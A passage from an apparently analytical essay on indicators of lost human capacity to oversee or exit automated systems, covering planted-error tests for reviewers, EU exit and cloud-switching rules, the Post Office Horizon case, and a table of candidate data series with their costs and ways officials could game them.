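In the first half-year, an officer had to see 93 planted images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Four times as many, or 372, would raise the reliability to about 0.9. Specialists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. By the last half-year, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images, more than any officer saw.

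At the airport, 2.9% of bags contained a planted image. If a caseworker checks 20 AI decisions a day and 3% are planted, it takes 155 working days, or about seven months, to reach 93 planted decisions. The method therefore suits jobs with many similar decisions. It would hardly work for a board that approves four large AI training runs a year, so a comprehension audit makes more sense there.

Planted cases may also keep reviewers alert. People are more likely to miss rare things, so a more accurate AI could make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. But if planted cases keep reviewers alert, they may do better during the test than they would without it.

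A tester should also count how many sound decisions reviewers reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The airport system couldn't measure these false alarms properly. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that planted cases mostly test for failures somebody already expects. Planted cases also don't test what happens after a reviewer notices a problem. The barrister who advised the Post Office identified faulty evidence in 2013, but the convictions stood for years.

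### Exit rules in EU law

European law offers some evidence that outsiders can monitor whether an organisation could leave a system it relies on. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for the technology services that support their critical or important functions, and to test and review those plans. Supervisors can therefore ask a bank how it would leave a supplier. Nobody outside the Post Office seems to have asked this about Horizon until it was far too late.

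The first annual report under the Act attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2026 the EU's banking regulator issued guidelines to help large banks prepare for the loss of a critical supplier (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*). But supervisors may have only limited control over the largest cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

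A written plan is also weak evidence that a firm could leave. The Post Office's 2013 and 2021 plans to replace Horizon both failed. *Mehr Nachweise, null Resilienz?* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) asks in its headline whether insurers are getting more documentation but no resilience.

Supervisory findings can be too common to serve as a warning. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the European Central Bank's latest review found security and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders. Suppose 10 of 100 banks will have a serious failure, and all 10 are among the 92 with deficiencies. Then about 11% of the banks with deficiencies will have a serious failure, compared with 10% of all banks. A supervisor would need a measure that better distinguishes between banks, such as how long each one took to move one service in a rehearsal.

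From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud providers from charging customers to switch, including for transferring their data to another provider. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists the costs customers may still have to pay: penalties for ending a fixed contract early, engineers to reconnect and test applications, fees to two providers during the transition, and rebuilding any feature that has no equivalent in the new system.

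Switching fees could be a misleading indicator of exit cost. Suppose leaving a provider costs a company €50,000 in switching fees, €300,000 in engineers' time and €150,000 in double payments. The ban on switching fees would cut the total by only 10%, from €500,000 to €450,000, but someone who tracked only the fees would conclude that lock-in had vanished. Nordqvist suggests an export test, in which a customer takes its data out before committing to a move and sees which files, permissions and logs need separate work. The results would be a much better indicator than the fee.

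The details of the ban on cloud switching fees are still unsettled. In October 2026 the Dutch regulator ACM was consulting on 52 pages of draft guidance, with a checklist of 28 questions about contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). The Digital Omnibus, a package meant to reduce companies' compliance costs, would amend the Data Act before anyone has seen how the ban works (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The EU's member states agreed their position on simplifying data and cyber reporting rules on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*).

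### Candidate series for the five signs

For each sign, someone could start collecting at least one data series within a year. The lead times below are guesses based on the six cases. They are measured to when the people in charge acknowledge a failure, because none of the signs clearly appeared before the failure itself. The costs are rough estimates.

| Sign | Series | Holder and frequency | Rough cost | Likely lead time | How to game it |
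|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent data | Response rate of the main household survey, and staff numbers at the statistics agency | The agency; monthly | Almost nothing where already published | Years | Count half-finished interviews as responses |
| Less independent data | World Bank statistical performance score | World Bank; yearly | Almost nothing | Years for a slow decline, possibly none for a takeover | Hold every expected survey, then alter the results |
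| Fewer people able to do the task | Share of standard cases that people get right without AI | Employers or licensing bodies; yearly | A day per person tested | Possibly years | Train people for the test, or let them use AI secretly |
| Fewer people able to do the task | Shares of planted errors and of sound decisions that reviewers reject | Employers, preferably with an outside tester; continuous | About 3% of reviewers' time, plus writing the cases | Months to years | Plant errors that are easy to spot |
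| Failing reforms | Share of promised reforms where the old measure or a close substitute still decides jobs or money after five years | An audit office or researchers; yearly | About 500 hours for 129 universities | Little or none | Promise less, or adopt a similar metric |
| Rising exit cost | Share of normal work an organisation can do for a day with the system off, and the time it takes to export its data | The organisation and its supervisor; yearly | High: slower service and engineers' time | Years | Rehearse on a quiet day with the easiest services |
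| Circular disputes | Number of disputes, and the share decided using evidence from outside the system | Tribunals, ombudsmen and operators; yearly | About 100 hours for 400 cases | A decade or more for Horizon | Settle awkward cases early, or call the supplier's reports independent |

The two figures in hours assume four hours to check each university's rules and fifteen minutes to classify each dispute.

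The World Bank scores countries out of 100 on matters such as which surveys they carry out, which standards they follow and how openly they publish. These scores can be compared between countries, whereas national response rates cannot, because surveys differ. But the scores are better at detecting slow neglect than fraud, because a government that followed every procedure and then changed the final total, as Argentina's apparently did, could still score well for some time.

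The register of reforms would have to record which of the four kinds of failure occurred, since an institution that quietly swaps one metric for a similar one would otherwise count as reformed. It would also need to include institutions that never promised reform, because otherwise a university could improve the national figure by refusing to promise any.

For disputes, both numbers in the table matter. Subpostmasters could not record a dispute in Horizon, so the Post Office's system would have shown hardly any, and a researcher would have had to count calls to the helpline. The share decided on outside evidence could also be low for an innocent reason, such as the system usually being right and appeals usually being weak. A low share would be more alarming if the operator had refused requests for logs or an independent check. So each entry should state whether the person could obtain outside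 evidence and, if so, whether it affected the decision.

Researchers should collect all of these series from ordinary institutions as well as suspect ones, so that they can count false alarms.

### The indicators are proxies too

Goodhart's law applies to these series as much as to any other measure. A second set of indicators could check the first, but officials could game the second set too, and any further set added to check it.

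The regress can stop quite early, as it does at the airport. On average, Buser and colleagues had over 1,000 planted images for each officer but only two or three covert tests. The images are much cheaper, so the airport can use them as a proxy every day. But finding a real knife in a real bag is very close to what security is for, so a few covert tests are enough to show whether the proxy still works. The regress is harder to stop where no such direct test exists, as in education, where nobody can give students a known amount of learning and check whether the exam detects it.

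The airport also shows how an indicator can become less useful over time. The average score on planted images rose over the four years until it no longer distinguished well between officers. The officers may have improved or may have learned to recognize the images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell which, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

Replacing more of the test questions would make memorising them less useful, but it would also make this year's score harder to compare with last year's, which is the main drawback of rotating measures. A tester could reduce this problem by keeping a small secret set of questions unchanged and replacing the rest.

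Having several independent holders helps if they make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. This is a concern for the first warning sign, because people checking the same incomplete record may all fail to notice what is missing. The holders need separate sources of data and funding. Seven Argentine provincial and city offices stopped publishing their own inflation estimates, whereas Cavallo could continue from abroad. Having several holders also duplicates work and lets officials pick whichever figure suits them when the holders disagree.

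Random audits are harder to prepare for, since nobody knows which case the auditor will choose. A small sample is enough, but the auditors must be qualified and have the right to see everything. An audit of Horizon that covered only the branch accounts would have found nothing wrong.

The easiest defence is to attach no rewards or penalties to the score. This removes much of the motive for cheating, but it can also remove the motive for acting on a bad result. EU rules require extra training for officers who score too low on planted images, and some airports also reward or penalise officers for their scores. A reasonable compromise would be for a bad score to trigger an investigation and nothing else. This also makes statistical sense, because a score can be good enough to judge a department even when it is too noisy to judge one person.

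If money is short, the best combination is probably a cheap data series with no rewards attached and a few random audits to check whether it still tracks the aim. Rotation matters most for skill tests, because people can memorise them. Separate holders matter most for official statistics, because one government could otherwise control them.

### How ready each sign is

From most to least ready, the order is roughly this:

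1. **Independent data.** Many countries already publish response rates, and some have decades of them. The difficulty is in telling a harmless decline from a dangerous one.
2. **Skill at delegated tasks.** The airport study shows that planted cases can work, at least in jobs with thousands of similar decisions. Few employers outside such jobs have a baseline from before they introduced AI.
3. **Exit cost.** EU law gives supervisors a reason to ask for exit plans and tests, but mainly in finance. The results are mostly private, and full rehearsals are expensive.
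4. **Circular disputes.** The records exist in case files and helpline logs, but someone would have to agree on categories and read them.
5. **Failing reforms.** People disagree about what counts as a reform or a failure, and a five-year deadline makes the series late by design.

How ready a sign is to be tracked is a poor guide to how useful it would be. Circular disputes rank fourth for readiness, but they were the earliest and most specific warning at the Post Office. One person could classify 400 cases in less than three weeks, and an ombudsman who already handles complaints about an automated system could start with last year's files.
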